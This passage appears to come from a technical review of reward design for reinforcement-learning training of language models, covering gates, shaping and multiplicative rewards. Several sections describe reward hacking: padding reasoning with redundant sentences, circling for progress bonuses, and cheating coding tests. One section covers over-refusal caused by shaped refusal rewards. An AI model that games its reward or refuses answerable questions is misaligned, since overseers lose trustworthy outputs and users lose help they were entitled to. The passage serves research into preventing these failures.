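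The trainer samples four outputs per prompt. If all four choose wrongly on a task that asks only for a choice, it adds the reference answer as a fifth output and sets the advantages directly. The reference gets +u and each wrong output gets −u, where

u = 1 − (the model's probability for the right choice)

If the model gives the right choice a probability of 10%, all four outputs will be wrong about 66% of the time, and u is 0.9. At 50%, all four will be wrong about 6% of the time, and u is 0.5. The correction is therefore strongest on the prompts where the model is most confidently wrong, which would otherwise provide the least learning signal.

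On pairs with planted errors, the full method scored 88.20%, and the gate without the added answers scored 85.62%. Without the gate, adding the answers raised the score only from 81.53% to 82.11%. Huang and colleagues do not explain why the gain was larger with the gate, and the ablation gives one score per variant with no measure of variation between runs.

A choice between two options is an easy case because the reference answer is a single label. For a long answer with citations, a trainer would have to write or collect a complete response that passes the gate. That response might be worded very differently from what the policy would write, and raising its probability would amount to supervised training on that example.

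### Warming up before the gate applies

The developer can also use supervised training to teach the model to imitate passing examples before starting reinforcement learning with the gate in place. If this raises the pass rate from 1% to 30%, the share of groups of eight in which every response fails drops from 92% to 6%.

Huang and colleagues trained their model to choose, locate and repair in this way for two epochs before applying the gated reward. After that stage alone, the model scored 79.18% on the planted errors, compared with 70.21% after supervised training on ordinary pairs. Kshirsagar's chess model also learned to imitate written analyses before it was trained with a reward that penalised illegal moves. Neither study reports results for gated training without this preparation.

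*SCOPE-RL* comes closer to testing the order of training, although its warm-up uses reinforcement learning. Before training, a teacher model breaks each problem into a chain of sub-questions with known answers. If the policy solves a problem in fewer than half of its eight attempts, it tries again with the sub-questions in the prompt. Its reward is then

R = 0.5·(share of sub-questions answered correctly before the first mistake) + 0.5·(1 if every answer in the chain is right, otherwise 0)

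A rollout that answers one of four sub-questions before going wrong gets 0.125, and one that answers three gets 0.375. These differences give the group some reward variance even if no rollout solves the main problem. The second stage drops the sub-questions and applies the correctness gate to the original problems.

| Training on DAPO-Math | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward only | 55.80% | 6,936 |
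| First stage only | 65.86% | 6,948 |
| Both rewards mixed from the start | 60.98% | 6,518 |
| First stage, then the gate | 66.35% | 5,815 |

The staged version beat the mixed one by 5.4 points. The researchers think this is because the gate has little to compare until the policy produces enough correct solutions. Almost all of the accuracy gain came from the first stage, while the gate mainly shortened the answers, by 16%. The first stage also added outside knowledge through the teacher's sub-questions, so its gain does not show how much a warm-up would help if it used only the information available to the baseline.

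Verma recommends a similar order for small projects: supervised training first, then partial credit if the reward is stuck at zero, and a correctness gate once the policy begins to exploit the combined reward. A supervised warm-up suits a format gate well because examples can show the required structure directly. It could help in cases like Hugging Face's format-first environment, where early models struggled with the markup.

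### Normalising each component separately

An oversized penalty can be fixed differently, by normalising each component of the reward separately. GRPO adds up the components and then normalises the total. GDPO, NVIDIA's method for rewards with several parts, normalises each component within the group and then adds up the results. It then normalises these sums over the whole batch, so that the updates do not grow with the number of components.

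When two rollouts are scored on two yes-or-no rewards and one rollout earns neither, GDPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 if the other earns one reward, and −1.41 and +1.41 if it earns both. GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also separates the two cases, but Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA found that this did not work as well in training. On a tool-calling task, GRPO without the division matched GDPO's gains in correctness but did not learn the required format.

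In the other experiments, GDPO's accuracy on AIME was up to 6.3 points higher than GRPO's with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 2.3 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter model. Correctness under GRPO began to fall after about 400 steps of mathematics training, while under GDPO it kept rising. GDPO's designers ran these comparisons themselves, though the tool-calling curves cover five runs per method.

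When a gate's pass-or-fail component is normalised separately from the quality score, the size of the penalty has no effect. The normalised values are the same whether failure scores −1 or −10, and only the component's weight determines how much it counts. The result still depends on how the failed output's quality score is treated. The table uses the earlier group of four, with a quality of 1.0 for the failed answer and equal weights for both components, and omits the final normalisation over the batch.

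| Rollout | Sum if failure cancels the quality score | Sum if the failed answer keeps its quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Fails, quality 1.0 | −2.91 | −0.64 |
| Passes, quality 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.83 |
| Passes, quality 0.5 | +0.87 | +0.11 |
| Passes, quality 0.9 | +2.05 | +1.36 |

GDPO also needs the gate. If the failed answer keeps its quality score, it ranks above the weakest passing answer, and the reward behaves like a weighted sum again. Cancelling the score on failure puts that answer last and keeps the passing answers clearly separated. Even with the gate, GDPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group fails, because every component is then constant.

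Opposing reward components can also cancel. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts that earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another, and write that GDPO would give them nonzero advantages. But with equal weights, each rollout's normalised values add up to zero, so GDPO recovers a signal only if the weights differ.

Verma blames a conflict of this kind for four failed attempts to train the search agent with separately normalised reward components. A rollout that searches well tends to be more correct and better grounded, but it also costs more. Verma argues that normalising the components separately makes them conflict and weakens the signal for correctness. None of the four attempts did better than an earlier agent whose gated reward was a single number.

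The book calls the result a "clean negative", but the runs do not support such a firm conclusion. Verma gives no measured score for the first two versions, and the second was unstable or crashed. The third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. The successful agent also used a separate technique to keep its outputs varied, so the form of the reward may not have been the only difference.

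Verma's method also differs from NVIDIA's, though both are called GDPO. The book calls its method its own variant, and its description doesn't include a final normalisation over the batch. In NVIDIA's tests, removing that step sometimes made training fail. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses NVIDIA's version, with that step, to train a search agent. Verma's other objection is that a correctness gate already keeps behavioural rewards secondary to correctness. This is compatible with NVIDIA's advice, since Liu and colleagues recommend making easier rewards conditional on harder ones within GDPO.

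## What does a shaped reward offer instead?

When every rollout fails a gate, a shaped reward can still rank them by how close they came to passing. But the policy may learn to collect the partial credit instead of finishing the task. One form of shaping provably avoids this, but most partial credit in language-model training does not take that form.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

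Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. The number might measure how close the agent is to its goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s', the trainer adds

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that the best policy under the modified reward is also the best under the original one, and vice versa.

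The reason is that the added terms cancel along an episode. If the agent passes through states s_0, s_1, …, s_T, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Every potential between the first and last states is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so the shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

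*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the whole reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

Since the totals don't change, the benefit is that the agent gets feedback at each step instead of waiting for the end. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its value estimates. The shaping therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good. A bad guess can slow learning, but it doesn't change what the agent should eventually learn.

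### The potential at the end of an episode

The final potential must be set carefully when a gate can end the episode early. Suppose a search agent is in a state with a potential of 0.6 and has a 30% chance of earning a final reward of 1. If it cites an invented record, a termination gate ends the episode with a score of −0.2. The table shows the expected return of each choice from that state, without discounting.

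| Shaping | Continue | Fail the gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Potential of zero at every ending | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Potential of zero at ordinary endings, 0.6 after a gate failure | −0.30 | −0.20 |

If the potential is zero at every ending, shaping subtracts 0.6 from the return of both choices, and the difference between them stays at 0.5. If the trainer doesn't reset the potential to zero when the gate ends the episode, the agent loses its progress credit only by continuing, so failing becomes the better choice.

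At a cut-off that exists only to save computation, the trainer should keep the last state's potential along with the critic's estimate.

### A bonus for going back and forth

An ordinary progress bonus does not cancel out in this way. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives an example with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal.

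A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still loses 1, so moving forward and back gains 1 point each time. The potential-based version gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The shaping term still adds 3 for a forward move, but it subtracts 3 for a backward move. In the table, the goal has a potential of zero.

| Route | No shaping | Progress bonus | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
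| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| One move back and forth, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Ten moves back and forth, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 77 |

With the progress bonus, the agent's total reward grows the longer it delays reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

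### Why partial credit changes the goal

Most shaping in language-model training scores a finished answer. If the answer counts as a single action, the episode goes straight from the prompt to a terminal state with a potential of zero. The potential-based term is then −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer. Partial credit that differs between answers is therefore not potential-based and lacks the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

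The same problem arises in long episodes when GRPO scores each rollout by its total reward. All the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so potential-based shaping adds the same constant to each total and leaves the advantages unchanged. It therefore doesn't help when every rollout in a group fails. A bonus that helps in that case has to change the differences between totals, which may also change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping is useful only to methods that learn from rewards at individual steps.

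Scores for individual claims show how the goal can change. Suppose a reward gives +1 for each claim that the source supports and −1 for each claim that it doesn't. A claim with probability p of being supported adds 2p − 1 on average, so the best policy includes every claim that is more likely than not to be supported. With a penalty of k instead of 1, the claim is worth adding when

p > k / (k + 1)

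The designer would need a penalty of 19 to deter claims that are less than 95% likely to be supported.

Scoring the share of supported claims creates a different incentive, which is to add easy, true claims. An answer with one invented claim among four scores 0.75. Adding 16 true claims raises the score to 0.95, although the invented claim is still there.

Partial credit can still be worth this risk. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one competition problem that it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. A right-or-wrong reward raised the success rate to 10.2%, while a reward that also gave credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%.

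The researchers trained and tested on the same problem and built the milestones from its known solution, so the experiment shows what accurate partial credit can do in an ideal case. They also first trained another version of the model to avoid the right answer. Under partial credit, that version earned an average reward of about 0.6 but never solved the problem, so a rising shaped reward does not necessarily mean that the model is succeeding more often.

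In a simpler task, Clay and colleagues rewarded models for reproducing a line from a film. Before training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the exact line in about 0.5% of attempts. This rose to 10% after training with an all-or-nothing reward, and to nearly 50% with a reward based on edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn the output into the correct line. But when they first trained the model to produce the line more often, it reached 98.7% with the all-or-nothing reward and did worse with the edit-distance reward, probably because near misses already received most of the reward.

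A nearly correct identifier is as useless as any other wrong one. If the real record is 4482, an answer that cites 4428 has two of the four digits wrong, but a reward that falls in proportion to edit distance would still give it half credit.

### Scoring each sentence of the reasoning

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies partial credit to the sentences that small models write before answering a question about a supplied text. A right-or-wrong reward reinforces false reasoning whenever the answer is right. On a set of news questions, the text supported 67.4% of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers, but only 6% of the model's reasoning traces had no unsupported sentences.

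FaithRL runs a hallucination detector on each sentence. When the final answer is right, each sentence scores +1 if the text supports it and −1 if not. When the answer is wrong, the whole trace scores −1, so the sentence scores are gated on correctness.

During training, the DeepSeek model learned to write supported sentences that added nothing. Asked which of two films had the director born earlier, it repeatedly restated who had directed each film and noted that this matched the text. It mentioned both birth dates but never compared them. Like the move back and forth in Klassen's example, each restatement earned a reward without bringing the model closer to an answer.

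Nie and colleagues responded with a penalty for redundancy. For each sentence, the trainer finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the detector accepts the new sentence, the trainer reduces its reward by 0.2 for each restatement of that earlier sentence so far, including the new one, to a minimum of zero. The first restatement therefore receives 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth 0. A separate penalty discourages repeated wording.

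This reduces the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it. FaithRL compares each token's reward with the average over all tokens in the group. If that average is 0.5, the first two restatements still have positive advantages.

The table compares FaithRL with GRPO using a right-or-wrong reward. Scores are averages over five question-answering benchmarks. Support is the share of answers that a language-model judge found supported by the text, and F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer.

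| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | Support | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| | F1 | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Support | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| | F1 | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Support | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |
| | F1 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

These are averages of five runs for the trained models. FaithRL also improved the reasoning. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. This share was measured with a different model from the detector used in training, so the DeepSeek model did not just learn to satisfy that detector.

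The sentence scores may not account for most of the improvement, however. When the detector flags a sentence, FaithRL also cuts the rollout there and samples a new continuation from the supported part. The two rollouts differ only after the cut, so comparing them targets the faulty sentence. Without this resampling, the DeepSeek model's support rate was only 67.2%, about where it started and ten points below plain GRPO, although its F1 of 54.3 was much higher than GRPO's. Removing the redundancy penalty lowered support by only 1.9 points and F1 by 1.2. Nie and colleagues did not test resampling without the sentence scores.

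### Credit for evidence behind a correct answer

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit to search agents answering questions that contain many linked clues. A right-or-wrong reward lets an agent guess from the last few clues and ignore the rest. The paper's Citation-aware Rubric Reward (CaRR) checks whether the agent has established each clue.

Before training, a language model breaks each question into single factual statements, with placeholders for the people, places or things the agent must find. A statement counts only if the agent's response names everything the statement refers to, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported statements links it to the final answer. The last requirement stops the agent from earning credit for true but unrelated facts.

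The evidence score e is the share of statements that pass, divided by the highest share in the group. The reward combines it with the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

R = 0.7·o + 0.3·o·e

A correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1, and a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of its evidence. A rollout also gets 0 if it has a format error or exceeds the length or tool-call limit. The graded evidence score therefore counts only when a rollout passes all of these hard gates.

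The table gives the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter agent on four search benchmarks, calculated from the reported scores.

| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
| Right or wrong only | 28.7% |
| Evidence score added for every rollout | 27.1% |
| Evidence score for correct answers, no chain required | 31.9% |
| Full CaRR reward | 36.6% |

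Adding the evidence score to every rollout's reward left the agent worse than before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues explain that when few rollouts in a group are correct, wrong answers with good evidence get positive advantages. A weighted sum reinforces well-written fabrications in the same way, because the score for writing compensates for the fabrication.

Partial credit for wrong answers sometimes helped, however. In the same experiments, a method called E-GRPO gave wrong answers credit for naming the right intermediate people or places. It beat the right-or-wrong reward by 1.9 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points with a 30-billion-parameter one. E-GRPO compares names with a list of correct ones, while CaRR accepts any name that fits the cited evidence. A wrong answer can therefore earn more misleading credit under CaRR if the reward isn't gated.

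The full CaRR reward beat the right-or-wrong reward by 8.0 points with the smaller model and 6.0 with the larger. It also led the larger model to collect more evidence. On questions with an average of 10.1 statements each, the model connected 5.2 of them to its answer, compared with 4.0 after right-or-wrong training, though that was still only about half.

The size of the gain is uncertain because it depends on the evidence weight. With the weight at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the smaller model averaged 30.8%, and at 0.5 it averaged 32.4%. Zhang and colleagues compared these weights on the same benchmarks used for their main results, and they don't report how much results vary between training runs.

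Grading the evidence also limits the damage from the judge's mistakes, as averaging claim scores does. In a manual review of 164 statements, the judge's verdict on the evidence was right for 95.1% of them. One false rejection among ten statements lowers a correct answer's reward by only 0.03 if another rollout in the group has a perfect evidence score.

### Rewarding refusals

A shaped reward can also count a refusal as correct when the evidence is missing. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer from retrieved documents, or to reply with a fixed refusal string if the documents don't contain the answer.

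The reward is a sum of terms, with no gate. The correctness term is +φ for a right answer or a justified refusal and −φ otherwise, with φ rising from 3 to 7 during training. The format term is +1 or −1. A general reward model scores fluency and helpfulness. The main addition is a relevance term, which takes a ranking model's score for how relevant the reasoning is to the question and subtracts the score of the most relevant single document. The model gains from this term only if it combines information better than any one document does.

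The table gives averages over four datasets. Distractors are irrelevant documents mixed in with the relevant ones.

| Result | Before training | Without relevance term | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals when evidence is missing | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Correct answers, relevant documents only | 43.3% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| Correct answers, with distractors | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
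| Wrong refusals, relevant documents only | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Wrong refusals, with distractors | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

After training, the model refuses more often both when it should and when it should not. The relevance term reduces the unnecessary refusals but leaves them two to three times as common as before training. The worst result was on StrategyQA, a dataset whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, where the model wrongly refused 85.6% of questions when distractors were present.

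The correctness term helps explain this caution. When the documents do contain the answer, a refusal and a wrong answer both cost φ. Let m be the probability that the evidence is missing, and a the probability that the model answers correctly when it is present. Refusing is right with probability m and answering is right with probability (1 − m)·a, so on this term alone refusing pays when

m > a / (1 + a)

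A model that gets half of the answerable questions right should therefore refuse whenever it estimates a more than one-in-three chance that the evidence is missing. Changing φ does not move this threshold, because it scales both sides of the comparison between answering and refusing equally. To reduce unnecessary refusals, the designer would have to penalize them more than wrong answers, or reward justified refusals less than right answers.

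Rajapakse and de Rijke report relative improvements of 43.3% in refusal accuracy and 39.8% in robustness to distractors, but the averages in their results come to 44% and 34%. Their accuracy measure also counts an answer as wrong if it lacks the required tags, so some of the improvement over the untrained model may come from better formatting. They did not compare the summed reward with a gate.

### Penalties inside a medical reward

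Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, claim that penalties inside a weighted sum reduced reward hacking. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice medical questions. The models had to reason inside one pair of tags and put the answer in another. Some responses stated the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and others put the reasoning outside its tags. The reward was

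R = 1.0·R_binary − 0.5·P_answer − 0.3·P_structural

R_binary is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. The paper gives no value for a correct answer in the wrong format, which is one of the cases the method is meant to discourage. P_answer measures how closely the reasoning resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and counts only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. P_structural is a fixed penalty for too many words before the reasoning section.

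These penalties are too small to rank every violation below every compliant response. A response that gives the correct answer but takes the maximum penalty for revealing it early still earns 0.5, while a response with proper reasoning and a wrong answer earns 0.

The hacking rate in the results is the share of responses that violated either rule. Both trained versions in the table started with supervised training on worked examples, but only one used the composite reward.

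| Model and test set | Before training | Without composite reward | With composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same dataset | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, different dataset | 30% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen, same dataset | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, different dataset | 57% | 45% | 20% |

The composite reward helped Qwen on both datasets but raised Llama's hacking rate on unfamiliar questions, where Llama's accuracy also fell from 20% to 15%. Each test used only 200 questions, and training used 1,000.

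The hacking rate also relies on the same detectors as the penalties, so a model that revealed its answer in words the detector missed would appear to have stopped cheating. A separate comparison at several detector settings suggests that the answer penalty did little, because early answers made up at most 1% of responses even without it. Nearly all the improvement in that comparison came from a drop in structural violations, from 13% to 2%.

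The human evaluation cannot show whether the composite reward helped, because it compared the trained Llama model with the original, not with the version trained without that reward. Its statistics are also inconsistent. Bin Tarek and Beheshti write that participants chose the trained model's responses more than five times as often as the original's in 150 comparisons. A preference that strong would give a chi-square statistic of at least 27 in their test, but they report 13.36.

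Qwen's results are still plausible, because a model loses little by moving its reasoning inside the tags. A penalty of 0.3 can be enough when breaking the rule brings no extra reward. But an invented fact can make a failed answer look complete, so the same penalty might not deter a model from inventing one. Bin Tarek and Beheshti did not test for invented facts or contradictions.

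## Which designs lie between a hard gate and a weighted sum?

A hard gate cancels an output's other points after a failure, while a weighted sum leaves them alone. The designs in between cancel some of those points. Several multiply one score by another. Others adjust the penalty during training, or rank outputs instead of adding up their points.

To compare the designs, suppose an agent has to say when a refund went out, and the reference answer is "3 May 2026". The correct answer gives that date. A nearly correct answer gives 5 May 2026, which shares two of the three words, so its F1 (the word-overlap score) is 0.67. An invented answer gives 14 June 2025 and cites a record that doesn't exist. Its F1 is 0, but it is the best written of the three. In the table, F is the F1 score and q is the presentation score.

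| Reward | Correct (F = 1, q = 0.5) | Nearly correct (F = 0.67, q = 0.2) | Invented (F = 0, q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: F + q | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Hard gate: F + q if F = 1, otherwise 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth gate: F + F·σ(F)·q | 1.37 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Product: F·q | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Stronger product: F²·q | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| One-sided veto, on standardised scores | +0.95 | −0.90 | −1.34 |

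The weighted sum ranks the invented answer above the nearly correct one, and the hard gate gives both the same score. The other designs rank the invented answer last, below the nearly correct one. Separating the two isn't always desirable. Under the smooth gate, GRPO would give 5 May a slightly positive advantage (+0.09), although the date contradicts the record.

### Opening the gate gradually

The smooth gate is the one that Verma adopted for the search agent after the summed reward failed. The full reward is

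R = F + F·σ(F)·A

where A is the grounding score minus the tool-use penalties. The F1 score stands outside the gate, so a partly correct answer always earns something.

Verma argues that a gate which jumps from 0 to 1 makes updates unstable near the jump and gives an almost-correct answer no gradient, while a smooth one keeps the reward differentiable. But policy-gradient training doesn't differentiate the reward. The average reward of a policy π with parameters θ is the sum of π(y)·R(y) over all possible outputs y, and its gradient is

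Σ R(y)·∇π(y)

Only the probability π(y) depends on the parameters, so R(y) can be a smooth function or a step function. F1 also changes in steps, since it can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 when a three-word answer is compared with a three-word date.

The smooth gate is useful in practice because it ranks near misses. For example, if two answers have an F1 of 0.67, but one is well grounded (A = 0.4) and the other is not (A = 0), the smooth gate gives them 0.84 and 0.67. If the gate opened only at an F1 of 1, both would get 0.67, and the policy would learn nothing about grounding from a group of such answers.

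Verma's ablations don't test this benefit, because none of them uses a hard gate. One run replaced the gate with a constant, which turns the formula back into a weighted sum with smaller secondary weights. Verma rates that run the worst of the four changes to the reward's structure or training, but gives no scores for the comparison. That ranking is weak evidence for tying secondary rewards to correctness, and it doesn't show whether the tie should be smooth. In the small *H²R* ablation, the hard gate did slightly better than a softer variant.

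The smooth gate also removes the penalties in A, along with the grounding score, when F is 0. A wrong answer after one search then scores the same as a wrong answer after fifty searches and ten malformed calls. Verma introduced the search penalty to stop agents from flooding the search tool, but it has no effect on questions the agent gets completely wrong.

The penalties need a cap because they apply to a correct answer at 73% of their strength. If A falls below −1.37, a correct answer scores less than the zero that a wrong answer gets. With A at −2, a correct answer would score −0.46. Moving the penalties outside the gate would again penalize wrong answers for wasted searches. But an agent with little chance of success could then raise its reward by giving up early, as it can when each step carries a penalty.

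### Giving credit for steps behind a correct answer

*StructReward*, the method for reasoning about images and text, combines a hard correctness gate with terms outside it:

R = 0.10·format + 0.25·correct + 0.75·correct·steps·(1 + 0.15·consistent)

Here "steps" is the share of the model's reasoning steps whose results match a reference solution, and "consistent" is 1 if the last step agrees with the final answer and 0 otherwise. The other two terms are also 0 or 1. If all three refund answers had the right format, the two with wrong dates would each earn 0.10. The correct one would earn 0.78 if half its steps matched and its last step agreed with its final answer.

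Under this reward, matching steps can't compensate for a wrong answer, but a correct answer can still get a negative advantage. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight are wrong and score 0.10 each, and three are correct with every step matching and score 1.21 each. The eighth is correct but takes a different route, and only one of its six steps matches. It scores 0.49, below the group average of 0.57, so the update makes this correct solution less probable. The paper acknowledges that valid alternative derivations can lose credit.

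A model can raise its reward by leaving out steps that don't match. Step credit is the share of the model's written steps that match, so a six-step solution with three matches gets half the credit, and deleting the three unmatched steps would double it. The whole training procedure raised average accuracy by 3.6 to 4.4 points across three model sizes, but the ablations remove only other parts of the training, not the gate.

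### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use a multiplier to keep answers short. Their method, GR³, changes the task reward R to

R' = R · S, where S = 1 / (1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄)

Here ℓ is the length of the answer and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group. With α at 0.33, the value used for mathematics, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

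With a right-or-wrong reward, this is the same as a hard gate on the length penalty. A gated penalty subtracts 1 − S from correct answers and nothing from wrong ones. Under either rule, a correct answer gets S and a wrong one gets 0.

The two rules differ when the reward is graded. GR³ subtracts R·(1 − S), so the length penalty grows with the quality of the answer. With a gate, the designer has to pick a quality threshold above which the full penalty applies. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds while training a chat model with scores from a reward model, which predicts human preferences. At every threshold they tried, the task reward ended up below that of plain GRPO, and the responses became shorter than the original model's. GR³ matched GRPO's reward and controlled length without over-shortening the responses.

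They blame the discontinuity at the threshold, but the direction of the jump may matter more. With a threshold of 0.5 and an answer of average length, a quality of 0.49 earns 0.49, while 0.51 earns only 0.26 after the penalty, so the better answer gets the lower reward. But this explanation is uncertain because the value of α listed for chat is only 0.00133. If the threshold test used that value, the drop would be about 0.001 and could matter only between answers of almost equal quality.

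In either case, the result doesn't apply directly to gates on fabrication. The threshold in this experiment adds a penalty when an answer becomes good, while a gate on invented records rewards improvement by removing a penalty when the answer no longer contains any.

The more relevant comparison is with an additive length term, which quickly shortened answers and worsened task performance at every weight that Li and colleagues tried, much like the brevity reward in the earlier experiments. With GR³, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 and used 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens with GRPO without a length factor.

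A multiplier that is too strong can also discourage good answers. Li and colleagues therefore choose the largest α for which an answer with the top reward and average length keeps a non-negative advantage in about 99.9% of cases, measured early in training. No value of α can prevent every correct answer from getting a negative advantage, because when all the answers in a group are correct, GRPO still gives a negative advantage to those that score below the group average. Li and colleagues leave such groups out of training.

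### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI uses a product for a more serious kind of failure. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a safety-training method that OpenAI built into GPT-5. For prompts that raise safety concerns, the reward is

r = h · s

where h is a helpfulness score and s is a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully follows the safety policy gets an s of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation gets something in between.

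The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. A refusal can therefore earn a substantial reward, while a severe violation earns nothing. A hard gate alone doesn't guarantee that an honest refusal earns more than a failure.

Multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) is less strict than the aim Yuan and colleagues describe, which is to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy. Suppose a refusal with good alternatives has h = 0.4 and s = 1, and a more detailed answer with a borderline violation has h = 0.9 and s = 0.5. The violating answer gets the higher reward, 0.45 against 0.40 for the refusal.

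A product still allows one score to compensate for another as long as neither is zero. Taking logarithms makes this clear:

log r = log h + log s

Training on r isn't the same as training on log r, but both rank individual outputs in the same order, and the right-hand side is a weighted sum. High scores on other components can therefore compensate for a low score unless it is exactly zero. If a lenient judge gave the invented refund answer an accuracy of 0.2 instead of 0, its product would be 0.18, above the near miss at 0.13. A designer who wants a product to block fabrication therefore needs a checker that can return exactly zero.

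To test safe-completions, OpenAI trained two models on a setup similar to that of o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models. One model used safe-completions, and the other used refusal training, which rewards a model for complying or refusing according to the request. The test set had about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The safe-completions model gave safer responses to dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe as the other on clearly benign or malicious ones. Yuan and colleagues also report that its responses were more helpful and its failures less severe.

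These results support the method as a whole but don't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The two models also differed in their supervised examples, and refusal training doesn't combine the same two scores through a weighted sum or a hard gate.

### How strong the multiplier should be

A designer can make a soft gate stricter by raising its multiplier to a power. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, do this with a classifier called the auditor. It reads the internal activations of a reward model and estimates the probability A that a response earned its score honestly. They train it against a second model that tries to get high scores without being caught. The reward is then

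R' = R · A^γ

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets the severity. With γ at 0 there is no gate. As γ grows, any response with A below 1 approaches a reward of 0.

In a test on 1,000 high-scoring responses, the auditor gave genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. The table shows those two averages raised to different powers.

| γ | Multiplier at A = 0.89 | Multiplier at A = 0.21 |
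|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.31 | almost 0 |

By γ = 2, the exploit has already lost 96% of its reward. Raising γ further can reduce that reward only slightly, but it continues to cut the reward for the genuine response.

Beigi and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. A value of 2 worked best against excessive length and against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For models that cheated on coding tests, the best value was 3. Higher values reduced reward hacking further but also lowered the quality of the work. At the best settings, genuine responses kept 79% to 82% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%.

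A strict soft gate also changes the order of the good responses. Suppose the auditor scores two genuine responses of equal quality at 0.95 and 0.80. The first gets 1.2 times the reward of the second at γ = 1, and 5.6 times at γ = 10. The policy then learns more from the auditor's confidence than from quality. Even at the best settings, the rank correlation between the original and gated rewards of genuine responses was only 0.58 to 0.75. A hard gate keeps accepted responses in their original order, but it cancels the reward of any good response it rejects.

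The method's designers tested the soft gate on coding tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. Compared with ordinary training on the reward model, it reduced the share of solutions that cheated from 56.9% to 18.4% and slightly raised success on the first attempt, from 37.1% to 38.4%.

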